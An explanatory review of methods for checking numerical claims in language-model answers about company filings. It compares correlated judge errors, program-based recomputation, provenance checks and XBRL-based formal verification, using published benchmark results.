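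People usually seek an independent checker by choosing a model from another developer, but this helped less than expected. Using probes to read each model's verdict, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Changing families has a limited effect because, under the formula, much of the overlap comes from the error rates themselves, so a more accurate checker can help more than a less similar one. Reasoning was off in all these tests, and reasoning models may share fewer or more errors.

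More accurate models can be a problem because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often if they are more accurate, or if they have the same developer or underlying architecture. On some tests this agreement reached 60%, whereas random errors on a question with four options would match a third of the time.

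Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth about *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On this task, "wrong" means disagreeing with most of 100 human annotators, and people often disagree with each other about the answers. Sums have a definite answer, so the two-vote figure may not apply to them.

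A model is especially poor at catching its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) compared six models that checked answers to questions about medical images. Each one accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. Using a different model as the checker therefore helps somewhat, though its check is still far from independent.

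When both models make the same error in a financial figure, the cause is probably usually misleading material, such as the blurred scans in TreasuryQA Bench or an ambiguous term like "operating expenses". The models are less likely to make the same random slip in a long division.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The user asks each model about two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "expenses rose by more than 8%" and "expenses rose by 8% or less". If both models accept both statements, they must have accepted the same false one. In tests on other kinds of claim, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared, after the adjustment for saying yes. The rest were consistent mistakes, where both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. For example, if both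 models miscalculate the rise in Apple's expenses as 7.5%, they will accept "8% or less" and reject "more than 8%", so no contradiction will reveal the error.

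## The case for recomputing each figure with a program

Two language models may both miscalculate the rise in Apple's operating expenses as 7.5%, but a program with the right numbers and formula will always return 8.2%. Advocates of recomputation therefore want a model to translate a claim into a short program, and they want the program's result used to determine whether the claim is correct.

The idea dates from 2022, when two groups proposed nearly the same technique for answering questions. Gao and colleagues called it program-aided language models, and Wenhu Chen and colleagues called it Program of Thoughts. In both, the model writes its reasoning as code and an interpreter runs it, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Recomputation uses the same technique to check a claim that someone has already made.

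### From a sentence to a verdict

*FinGround*, which checks answers about company filings, goes through most of the steps that such systems share:

1. A model splits the answer into claims that can be true or false separately. "Apple's operating expenses rose 8.2% to $62.2 billion" contains two.
2. It assigns each claim to one of six types: numerical (a stated value), temporal, entity-attribute (such as who the finance chief is), comparative, regulatory or computational (a derived figure such as a profit margin). Growth rates count as comparative.
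3. It matches the claim with evidence from the filing.
4. If the claim is computational, it picks the implied formula from a library of 47 templates and takes the operands from table cells.
5. It calculates the result and accepts the claimed figure if the two differ by no more than 0.5%.

For the rise in Apple's expenses, the calculation and comparison take a few lines of Python:

```python
opex = {2025: 62151, 2024: 57467, 2023: 54847}  # millions of dollars

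def growth(year):
    return 100 * (opex[year] - opex[year - 1]) / opex[year - 1]

def check(claimed, year):
    return abs(growth(year) - claimed) <= 0.05

check(8.2, 2025)  # True, because growth(2025) is 8.151
check(7.5, 2025)  # False
```

This check rejects all seven wrong answers from the Apple example, including the sign error, the scale error and the invented 11.3%, regardless of how confident the model was or how often it repeated the figure.

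The choice of tolerance affects which answers pass. The code above uses Hall and colleagues' rule, which allows a difference of half a unit in the last reported place. FinGround's 0.5% tolerance is ambiguous, and either reading gives a wrong result here. If it is a share of the calculated value, the correct answer of 8.2% fails because it is 0.6% higher than 8.151. If it means half a percentage point, the wrong answer of 8.4% passes.

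The errors a program can catch also depend on where it gets its operands. *VeryTrace* (2026), a system for checking a model's written reasoning, reruns each calculation with the values the model already stated and sends deductive steps to a language model for review. This rerun catches arithmetic slips, but the reviewing model would have to detect a wrong denominator. A program that starts from the filing can also catch a wrong formula or operand.

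### How much of FinGround's gain comes from arithmetic

The main test of *FinGround* used 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which contained 4,847 claims. Computational claims were wrong most often, at 28.4%. The system had an F1 of 91.4 out of 100 for detecting wrong claims, compared with 72.8 to 79.1 for five general methods. SelfCheckGPT had the lowest score. These are the results by type of claim:

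| Type of claim | Share of claims | SelfCheckGPT F1 | FinGround F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 31.2% | 68.2 | 88.1 | 19.9 |
| Temporal | 18.7% | 74.1 | 92.3 | 18.2 |
| Comparative | 16.8% | 70.8 | 89.7 | 18.9 |
| Entity-attribute | 14.3% | 79.5 | 95.6 | 16.1 |
| Computational | 13.8% | 71.3 | 90.2 | 18.9 |
| Regulatory | 5.2% | 71.6 | 91.8 | 20.2 |

In Guo, Wu and Yiu's figures, numerical and regulatory claims, which need no arithmetic, gained more than computational claims. They nevertheless say that computational claims gained the most, and they credit the formula templates. Much of the advantage must come from something other than the templates, probably from training on financial examples and from a weak baseline. The version of SelfCheckGPT used as the baseline compares samples by the similarity of their text, which is poorly suited to distinguishing 8.2% from 7.5%.

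Another result is more favourable to recomputation. When Llama and Claude models wrote the answers, FinGround's F1 fell by only 1.8 points on computational claims, because the arithmetic is the same whichever model wrote the claim. It fell by 5.2 points on comparative claims, because models phrase these differently and the change in wording makes them harder to interpret.

The paper claims that existing detectors miss 43% of computational errors, but this figure comes from testing one detector, FActScore, on 200 computational claims. FActScore is a general method that, like FinGround, splits text into small facts. FinGround caught every error in the sample and had an F1 of 98.5, well above its 90.2 on computational claims overall, so the 200 claims were probably easier than most. The two systems also split answers and find evidence differently, so the test can't isolate the effect of recomputing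 the figures.

FinGround did worse on near misses. Its recall was 71.4% on 50 claims whose wrong values were within 5% of the truth, as the 8.4% figure for Apple is. A program that recalculates detects a 3% error as easily as a 30% one, so a language model probably judged many of these claims by reading them. The paper attributes such failures to the component that matches claims with evidence, which has trouble when the values are close. Numerical tolerance thresholds caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

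In a four-week pilot, 24 analysts at a financial firm put 1,847 queries to the system and reported 27 errors that it had missed. The paper reports this as a false negative rate of 3.8%, but 27 is 1.5% of 1,847. A rate of 3.8% would require a base of about 710, which the paper doesn't explain. The analysts probably overlooked some errors too, so the true number missed is probably higher than 27, and the share of all errors that the system missed is unknown.

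About 15 of the 27 involved computational claims whose operands were not in the text the system had retrieved, so a program could not have recalculated them. The analysts most valued explanations that showed the source's figure next to the answer's, such as $4.2 billion in the source and $4.8 billion in the answer.

### Statements about a whole table

FinGround's templates suit ratios and growth rates, but many claims about tables have no standard formula. "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired" depends on a count across all the rows. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) had four open models write 20 such statements about each of 100 synthetic tables. Each model then wrote a Python function to test each of its statements. It received the column names but not the values, so it couldn't tailor the code to the data.

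The core of such a function can be a single line. If `mask` records which of the relevant rows fit the description, `mask.all()` tests the claim that all of them do, and `mask.mean() > 0.5` tests the claim that most do.

People then labelled 2,400 of the statements, and the programs' results matched their labels on 91.2%. The match rate depended heavily on the model that wrote the code. It was 79.7% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 97.5% for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

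The programs wrongly rejected 172 true statements and wrongly accepted 39 false ones, but about 80% of the statements were true, so there were far more chances to reject wrongly. The error rates were nearly even, with 8.9% of true statements rejected and 8.2% of false ones accepted. They give little support to Eida and colleagues' conclusion that the method errs on the side of caution. About 98% of the accepted statements were true because false statements were fairly rare.

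The reported mistakes were in the code, not in its execution. Some functions tested "most" as if it meant "all", or required both halves of an "X or Y" statement to be true. At least eight reported that no rows broke the rule but still returned "false". The tables were clean and had only 15 rows, so choosing the right cells was much easier than in a company filing.

*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared code with other ways of checking claims about real tables. A model could answer directly, reason in writing first, query the table in SQL (a database language), or write Python. The results table shows accuracy with a one-sentence instruction. TabFact consists of claims about Wikipedia tables, and SciTab consists of claims from computer science papers.

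| Model and claims | Direct | Written reasoning | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, TabFact | 64.1% | 84.5% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, TabFact | 58.6% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o, TabFact (400 claims) | 73.2% | 87.8% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, SciTab | 52.9% | 66.4% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, SciTab | 53.6% | 62.2% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, SciTab | 65.0% | 69.2% | 64.1% | 63.4% |

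Qwen and GPT-4o did slightly better with code than with written reasoning on the Wikipedia tables, but no model did better with code on the scientific ones. To find out why, Du and colleagues read 20 of the errors Qwen made with Python on SciTab. In 14 of them the problem was in the data, such as a vague claim that a result was "significant" or a wrong answer key. Six involved faulty code, and in four of those the program didn't run.

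Qwen's accuracy with Python on SciTab rose from 58.0% to 69.2% after an automatic procedure rewrote the instruction using examples of success and failure. This was slightly above its best result with written reasoning. The figures from before the rewrite therefore understate what code can do. They also understate it because the model still gave the verdict itself after seeing the program's output.

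### Giving the program the last word

A model may write a correct query but not base its verdict on it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 open models. For each TabFact claim, the model wrote a query and then gave a verdict without running it. The researchers compared this verdict with the one the query implied. They then edited the query so that it implied the opposite, for example by swapping a column or changing "greater than" to "less than", and asked for a new verdict.

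| Model | Verdict matched its own query | Verdict matched the edited query | Both matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 64% | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 66% | 77% | 56% |

Even the largest model's verdict failed to match its own query a third of the time. Guessing between two verdicts would match about half the time, so the lowest match rates probably also reflect queries that didn't work or replies in the wrong format. The models ran with reasoning mode off, and models that reason at length may do better.

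Prompting the models to treat the query as the ultimate truth and follow it over the original table didn't help. The share of cases where both verdicts matched stayed at 19% for Qwen3 8B and fell from 17% to 9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Taking the verdict away from the model did help. When Somov and colleagues had the model pass its query to a program and used the program's result as the verdict, the gap between the first and last columns mostly shrank to less than three percentage points. This is partly true by definition, since the verdict is now whatever the query returns and the model only has to copy the query correctly. But it also matters in practice, because someone who reads a query and finds it correct can rely on the verdict only if a program ran that query and nothing overrode the result.

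### Right code, wrong year

The main objection is that a program's exactness and repeatability can make a lookup error seem more authoritative than a model's opinion. Suppose a claim is about 2025, but the checker looks up 2024 by mistake. Then `check(4.8, 2024)` returns True and `check(8.2, 2024)` returns False, so the program approves the wrong figure and rejects the right one. The code is valid, the arithmetic is exact, and running it again gives the same result.

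A program is more likely to use the wrong column when the model that made the claim also writes the code, because whatever caused the first mistake may cause it again. Models can also introduce new errors as they write the code. Du and colleagues found that Python programs often contained table values that the model had copied into the code, which led to mistakes.

One reply is to control which numbers the code can use. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes VeNRA, which first turns a filing into a ledger of typed facts. Each row gives the company, measure name, value, unit, scale, period and a quotation from the source. A model then writes Python that uses these rows.

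The types prevent some mistakes. If a loan charges a benchmark rate plus 2.25%, the ledger labels the rate a formula and leaves the value blank, so no program can use 2.25% as the whole interest rate. If a table is in millions but one line is per share, the ledger gives that line its own scale.

Agand tested the ledger and the code separately and together on 171 financial questions. These are the shares of exactly correct answers:

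| | Ordinary search | Search with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasons in writing | 39.2% | 37.4% |
| Model writes code | 40.4% | 49.1% |

Neither change did much by itself, but together they added ten percentage points. Answers with an invented number fell from seven to two. Still, the full system got 87 questions wrong, and in 40 of those it hadn't found the right evidence. Almost a third of its programs failed to run on the first attempt. Typed operands make it harder to confuse one year with another, but they don't ensure that the right row is in the ledger or that the model will choose it.

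VeNRA tries to keep wrong rows out by checking each fact that a model extracts from the text against its source. This check rejected 754 of 2,541 proposed facts, or 29.7%. Agand doesn't report how many of the rejected facts were actually wrong, or how many wrong ones got through. Facts from tables, which contain most of the figures in a filing, don't go through this check because ordinary code extracts them.

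*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a stricter version for scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each list the numerical statements in a paper, and Python runs only after another reading of the document finds the same number as both models. This protects well against random misreadings, but less well against the shared mistakes that an ambiguous label can cause.

The third reply is to audit the code. VeNRA's auditor is a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters that reads the question, the source, the program and the answer, and gives a one-word verdict. It is instructed to check only whether the program uses the right numbers and logic, not to redo the arithmetic. For training, Agand took correct programs, replaced an operand in each with another number from the same document, ran the altered programs and put their results in the answers. The answer and program agree in these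 examples, so the auditor can find the error only by checking the source.

On 228 pairs of correct and sabotaged answers, the auditor classified both members of the pair correctly 93% of the time, compared with 5% for the same model before training. It caught 83.6% of naturally occurring errors and wrongly flagged 18.5% of valid answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the auditor would catch about 84 of them and raise about 167 false alarms, so only a third of its flags would be right. But only about 2% of the answers it approved would be wrong, compared with 10% of all the answers.

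Agand reports that the small auditor beat much larger models, including on swapped operands, where it got 12 of 13 pairs right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 11. The sample is tiny, and most of the larger models had to answer in a single token. The comparison is evidence that specialised training works under a tight time limit, but it is weak evidence of how well a large model could audit code if allowed to reason before answering.

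The most informative test of code and audit together is in *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026). Its system checks AI agents that write research papers. For every number an agent adds to a paper, it also writes a recipe, a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data. The recipe is not allowed to contain the printed number or read a file that the agent created during the session. A program runs the recipe and tests whether the result rounds to the number in the text.

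Nguyen and Bagci drew 300 numbers at random from papers that agents had revised, and people recalculated 122 of them by hand, including all the suspicious ones. They found 16 errors:

| Check | Errors caught (of 16) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for the number among stored results | 3 | 8 |
| Running the recipes | 14 | 27 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Recipes or audit | 16 | 31 |

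Searching for a matching value worked poorly because the agents had calculated most of their new numbers, so the correct values weren't stored anywhere. The recipes caught rounding mistakes and wrong units, such as 48 episodes out of 200 reported as 48 percentage points instead of 24. However, about two thirds of the recipes' flags were false alarms, so an author would have to check each one.

Nguyen and Bagci also found that the check has to run automatically. They planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to revise them. With no check, an average of 3.1 errors per paper remained. When the agent could run the check but didn't have to, 3.0 remained. When the check ran after every edit and reported the correct value, no errors remained, even when the agent was told not to weaken the paper's main results. Each planted error already had a correct recipe attached,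 so this was an easy test of the recipes, but it is strong evidence for running them automatically.

The two natural errors that the recipes missed are another form of the wrong-year problem. In one, the text gave the number of distinct data series as 14, when the right number was 12. The recipe also returned 14 because it counted two variants of existing series. The agent had misunderstood what it was counting, and its code repeated the mistake. The Opus audit caught both errors, but it reintroduces a model's judgement. The other way to keep the agent's misunderstanding out of the check is to use formulas that someone set without seeing the answer.

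## The case for proving each figure from filed data and fixed rules

A program that recalculates a language model's figure can repeat the model's mistake. Supporters of the strictest approach therefore want the program to take neither its values nor its formula from the model. The values must come from an official record, and the formula from a source that doesn't depend on the model's answer. The program accepts the figure if the values and formula imply it, rejects it if they contradict it, and abstains if either is missing.

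Simpler checks, called provenance checks, leave out the formula and test only whether the figure appears in the source. They suit figures that a model has copied, and their failures are much of the reason people are interested in the stricter version.

### Tying a figure to a record

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* describes a provenance check for chatbots that draw on a statistical database. When the chatbot looks up Philippine economic growth in 2024, for example, the database returns a record with an identifier, the country, the year and the value, 5.69201612823412%. The chatbot has instructions to write the figure inside a tag that carries the identifier. Before the answer appears on screen, a separate program finds the record and compares its value with the figure in the answer.

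If they match, the figure appears with a badge, and if they don't, it appears with a warning. A figure without a tag has no mark, which means that nothing has checked it. Because the display program adds the badges, a model can't produce one by writing "verified" in its text.

What counts as a match depends on a policy, which the developer or the data provider chooses:

| Policy | 5.69% | 6% | 6.4% |
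|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| Match after rounding to two decimals | Badge | Warning | Warning |
| Match after rounding to a whole number | Badge | Badge | Badge |

The last policy rounds both numbers before comparing them, so even 6.4% gets a badge. Other policies accept abbreviations such as K for thousand or allow a wider margin if the sentence has a word like "about".

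The comparison covers only the number, so if a model attached the 2024 record to a sentence about 2023, the values would match and the reader would see a badge on a figure from the wrong year. The protocol doesn't yet cover calculated figures such as Apple's 8.2%, and it relies on the model to tag its numbers. The proposal includes proofs that the program applies its rules correctly, but no measured error rates.

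*ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that writes research papers and tags each sentence containing a number with a line from the experiment's log. Of 639 numbers, 627 matched their line, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". However, the check allowed differences of up to 5%, so it would accept 8.4% when the log has 8.2%.

### One page or the whole filing

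Most answers have no tags, so the check has to search the source for the figure. *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (July 2026), an open study by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, measured how well this works. It used FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. FinanceBench's creators had run 16 model configurations on 150 questions and labelled all 2,400 answers by hand. Of these, 1,617 gave a figure, and 31% of those were wrong.

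| Reason for flagging an answer | Share of wrong answers flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Figure missing from the cited page | 57.4% | 45.5% |
| Figure missing from the whole filing | 3.6% | 27.3% |
| Figure missing from the cited page, and no simple formula yields it | 0.4% | 22.2% |
| Answer contains a false equation | 4.0% | 90.9% |

Searching the whole filing for a figure was useless as a check because almost any wrong figure appeared somewhere by coincidence. A filing contained a median of 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the cited page. The check's flags were right less often than random picks would have been.

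Searching only the cited page worked much better. Discarding the flagged answers would have raised the share of right answers from 69% to 78%. But more than half of the flags were false alarms, mostly because many right answers are calculated figures that the page doesn't print. The test also supplied the cited page, which FinanceBench lists as containing the evidence. A working system would have to find that page itself.

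About 22 answers contained a false equation, and about 20 of those answers were wrong. Blocking such answers automatically therefore makes sense, although it will catch few errors because false equations were rare.

The study also found a scale error in the benchmark. FinanceBench's correct answers appear in two released files, and the files differ by a factor of exactly 100 on 15 of 51 numerical questions. One file gives 1.9% where the other gives 0.019. A program that grades answers against the second file could mark a correct percentage as wrong.

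Another way to narrow the search is to compare the words around a number. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) did this for papers by AI research agents in *Beyond fabrication*. Their program looks for each figure in the agent's result files and scores how many words the figure's sentence in the paper shares with the label in the file. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if its score reaches a threshold and is higher than all of theirs.

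People judged 78 of the 85 certified figures to be properly supported. Searching for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of unsupported figures. But the program certified few figures, and people could trace 80 of the 126 it left uncertified, so a missing certificate was a reason to check further rather than evidence of an error.

### Some formula nearly always fits

In the Tesseract Academy study, excusing any figure that simple arithmetic on the page's numbers could produce did not help separate false alarms from real errors. The rule excused 629 of the 638 answers that gave a figure missing from the cited page. About 46% of the excused answers were wrong, almost exactly the share among all 638.

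A page with 69 numbers has 69 × 68 = 4,692 ordered pairs. Each pair gives a difference, a ratio and a percentage change, which makes about 14,000 results before counting formulas with three numbers. There are only 1,000 percentages with one decimal place between 0.1% and 100%, so many of them will match the result of some formula by chance.

A program that accepts any formula that produces the stated figure would approve both the invented growth rate of 11.3% and the near miss of 8.4%, because each can be calculated from Apple's income statement in a way no analyst would use. Selling and administration expenses in 2023 (24,932) divided by the cost of sales in 2025 (220,960) gives 11.3%. Research and development expenses in 2023 (29,915) exceed selling and administration expenses in 2025 (27,601) by 8.4%.

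*Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) describes this problem in training models to write programs, where "spurious programs" reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. In *HiTab* (2021), a set of questions about tables, a random search through 15,000 programs per question found an average of 6.1 that gave the right answer. Requiring the programs to meet at least two further constraints reduced the average to 2.1. A formula is therefore evidence for a figure only if something other than the figure determined the choice of formula.

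### What a filing records about each number

The operands need the same protection, because a number can be on the right page and still measure something other than what was asked. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three AI agents how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from the entry for one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

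Zhu and colleagues call this "right number, wrong account", and it made up 68% to 82% of each agent's failing claims. Their definition also covers correct arithmetic that leads to the wrong result. Without those cases, the share was 54% to 72%.

Ruling out such errors requires knowing what each number means. US companies provide much of this information in XBRL, a machine-readable tagging format for accounts. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026), a study of how companies change their accounts over time, gives an example from Apple's 2021 report. The printed figure is "880", and its tag identifies it as proceeds from issuing common stock, in US dollars, between 29 September 2019 and 26 September 2020, to the nearest million.

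Companies also have to file how their totals are calculated. A separate file called the calculation linkbase lists the line items in each total and gives each item a weight of +1 or −1. Apple's operating expenses, for example, consist of research and development (+1) and selling and administration (+1).

According to XBRL International, which publishes the standard, these rules can only relate different items and can't compare periods. The linkbase can therefore be used to prove that Apple's operating expenses were $62,151 million in 2025, but the formula for the 8.2% rise has to come from another source.

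### How VeriFin reaches a verdict

VeriFin, the system built by Hall and colleagues, combines these records with other sources of formulas. Suppose someone asks a model for Apple's operating expenses in 2025 and it answers 62,151.

1. A language model reads the question and the filing and proposes a plan, consisting of the measure, period, unit, operands and formula.
2. A program matches each operand with an XBRL concept. It looks first in the calculation linkbase, then in a registry of 126 financial concepts, and finally compares the wording of the labels.
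3. It finds a fact with that concept, the right period and the right unit, and takes the value from there. Usually this overrides whatever number the language model read from the page.
4. It looks for an authority for the formula, in a fixed order. An operation stated in the question comes first, followed by the linkbase, a registry of 59 financial measures and, last, a definition in the text of the filing.
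5. It passes the values, the formula and the model's answer to a solver called Z3.

The model's answer does not affect the first four steps. If the program can't find an operand or an authority for the formula, VeriFin abstains.

Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold. As *Sequent-Prover* (2026) explains, it can also return "unknown" if its method is incomplete or runs out of time. For the Apple total, it receives four constraints:

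- *x*₁ = 34,550
- *x*₂ = 27,601
- *v* = *x*₁ + *x*₂
- |*v* − 62,151| ≤ 0.5

All four constraints can hold together, so VeriFin's verdict is "Verified". If the model had answered 57,467, the total for 2024, the last constraint would conflict with the others and the verdict would be "Violated". The third verdict, "Abstain", also covers cases where Z3 returns "unknown".

VeriFin's tolerance of 0.5 is half a unit in the last reported place, or $0.5 million here. For the 8.2% rise, the formula comes from the wording of the question and the operands come from Apple's totals. Using those totals also rules out the 5.7% rise, which includes the cost of sales, because Apple's filed definition excludes that cost.

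Since every operand has a fixed value, ordinary subtraction would give the same result as Z3. The solver's main extra benefit is that it can list the constraints that conflict, although this doesn't always locate the error. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a separate system of similar design, gives the example of a model that put Texas Instruments' current assets in 2025 at $8,946 million. This is the correct sum of four lines in the filing, so rerunning the sum would confirm it. But the company's linkbase includes a fifth line, inventories of $4,804 million, which makes the total $13,750 million. Z3 detected the conflict but listed all seven constraints as part of it, so someone would still have to work out that inventories were missing.

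### What VeriFin caught and what it turned away

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers by six models to 600 questions about totals in company filings, a set they call XBRLFiling. For four of the models, they also tested a language model as a judge:

| Model that answered | Judge's false accepts | VeriFin's false accepts | Right answers VeriFin accepted | Right answers VeriFin rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
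| Qwen2.5-7B | 167 | 0 | 35 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 456 | 0 | 74 | 50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 87 | 0 | 304 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0 | 560 | 37 |

The result for Qwen3-30B is the most impressive. The judge accepted only 166 of the model's right answers, along with 87 wrong ones. VeriFin accepted 83% more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though a stricter check usually rejects more right answers.

The advantage is much smaller for GPT-5.5, which got only three answers wrong. VeriFin rejected all three, along with 37 correct answers, so a person who checked every rejection would find a real error about once in 13. More accurate models will make even fewer errors on questions like these, but many of the wrong rejections will probably remain.

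VeriFin also rejected more of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers than it accepted. Hall and colleagues found that the graders and the verifier sometimes used different criteria, so some of these rejections may reflect disagreement about which answers are correct. Other rejections came from mistakes in the language model's plan. In one, VeriFin compared a correct answer for 2025 with facts for 2026. In another, it treated the net value of property and equipment as the gross value and subtracted depreciation again.

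The wrong-year problem remains in this approach, but it usually causes a correct answer to be rejected. A wrong answer is accepted only if the plan and the answer are wrong in the same way, which is less likely but could happen if both came from models that misread an ambiguous question.

VeriFin abstained on 16 or fewer of each model's 600 answers, but far more often on questions from other sources. For GPT-5.5, it abstained on 20 of 67 FinanceBench questions and on 80 of 403 from TAT-DQA, a set based on financial reports. The judge accepted 31 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers to the TAT-DQA questions. VeriFin accepted none, but it rejected only 13 wrong answers, so it must have abstained on at least 18 of the 31. In several cases, the filing contained the necessary values, but VeriFin couldn't connect them to the concepts in the question.

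A rejection can also help a model correct its answer. When Qwen3-30B received the conflicting constraints, it fixed 46% of its rejected XBRLFiling answers on the first attempt, compared with 7% when it was simply told to try again. The two groups contained different answers, so the comparison is rough.

### How much a count of zero proves

The absence of false accepts is weaker evidence when there were few wrong answers to accept. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 92 wrong answers on XBRLFiling, and VeriFin rejected them all. If VeriFin accepts a share *p* of wrong answers in the long run, the chance of seeing no false accepts among *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is

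*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 92 answers this gives 3.2%, and for Haiku's 21 wrong answers on FinanceBench it gives 13.3%. Either rate would mean about three false accepts. Many users could tolerate three among the more than 450 right answers on XBRLFiling, but on FinanceBench they would be among only 28.

VeriFin rejected about 1,375 wrong answers across all six models on XBRLFiling. Counting all of them would reduce the limit to 0.2%, but it would overstate the evidence because the models answered the same 600 questions. If VeriFin has a faulty formula for one question, that fault could affect its verdict on every model's answer.

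The choice of questions is a bigger concern. Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the calculation relationships that companies file, and VeriFin uses the same relationships to check the answers. Because the answer key and the verifier share a formula, VeriFin is almost certain to reject a wrong total once it has found the right facts. XBRLFiling is therefore a good test of whether VeriFin can find facts, but it shows little about whether VeriFin can choose the right formula.

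The other two sets also suit the system. Nineteen of the 59 measures in VeriFin's registry are specific to FinanceBench and use definitions from its questions. For TAT-DQA, Hall and colleagues kept only questions with matching XBRL data and ran eligibility checks before testing. VeriFin decided 62% to 80% of those questions, but it would probably decide a smaller share of an analyst's unselected questions.

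The comparison with the judge is also uneven, because the judge was given passages from the filing but not the XBRL facts. Part of VeriFin's advantage may therefore come from better data.

Guan and colleagues provide a partial check from outside. They ran FinVerify on Haiku's released answers to the XBRLFiling and FinanceBench questions, using filings that they had retrieved themselves, and added three other sets:

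| Questions | Filed data available | Wrong figures accepted | Wrong figures rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | Yes | 1 of 96 | 94 | 17 |
| FinanceBench | Mostly | 4 of 22 | 11 | 6 |
| Multi-step answers by AI agents | Filing tables | 21 of 190 | 135 | 65 |
| FinQA | No | 49 of 93 | 25 | 46 |
| TAT-QA | No | 43 of 54 | 4 | 13 |

With filed facts and sums, FinVerify did almost as well as VeriFin. With only a passage and a table, it accepted more than half of the wrong figures on FinQA and most of them on TAT-QA. The filed data therefore seems to be the main reason for both systems' low rate of false accepts. The logic helps little when a language model has to supply the operands and no authority sets the formula.

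The four false accepts on FinanceBench are less serious than they look, because the answers may have been at least partly right. In each case, the answer's value appeared in the benchmark's written answer or followed from it, such as 20.0 where the benchmark gave "approximately $20 billion". The result for the agents' answers is probably too favourable, because Guan and colleagues designed FinVerify's error categories around the same wrong answers.

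### When the filed data are wrong or missing

A verifier that relies on filed data will repeat any mistakes in them. The US regulator's filing system accepts reports even if their totals don't add up. Martin checked 104,408 totals in 2,826 annual reports by 200 randomly chosen companies and found that 87.7% added up exactly as filed. Most of the others had a component with no value for that period. When every component had a value, 98.7% of the totals added up, allowing for the company's rounding.

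A sum can be correct even when its numbers are on the wrong lines, as happened with three years of Palantir's figures. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (2026) cites earlier research that found wrong amounts and wrong signs in XBRL filings. XBRL US, an industry body, publishes rules for detecting such errors, and Beskorovainyi (2026) describes these rules in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*. One rule flags negative values for items that should never be negative. Without such a rule, a verifier would accept an answer that copied the wrong sign and reject one that corrected it.

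Rounding can cause a correctly filed figure to be rejected. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* gives the example of debtors of €12.1 million and cash of €45.4 million, with current assets of €57.6 million. The rounded components add up to 57.5, although the exact amounts add up correctly. VeriFin's tolerance would be 0.05, so it would reject the company's own total. This should be rare, since only 0.4% of the totals in Martin's sample needed an allowance for rounding to pass.

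Two official values can also conflict without either being wrong. Apple's 2021 report gives "other" financing cash flow for 2020 as −126 million dollars, and its 2022 report gives 754 million for the same year. The later figure includes 880 million from issuing stock, which Apple had moved into that line. A verifier can't determine which value to use unless the question or the answer specifies the report.

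Many figures have no suitable tags. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra put a correct number in the wrong account in less than 2% of their claims about financial statements, which XBRL covers. The rate was 17% to 18% for reports of shareholdings, where the available tags don't capture what the numbers mean. The researchers needed 216 rules to build their answer key for all the types of filing, and only 22 of these followed an external authority. They chose the rest themselves, and other reasonable choices would have changed some of the answers.

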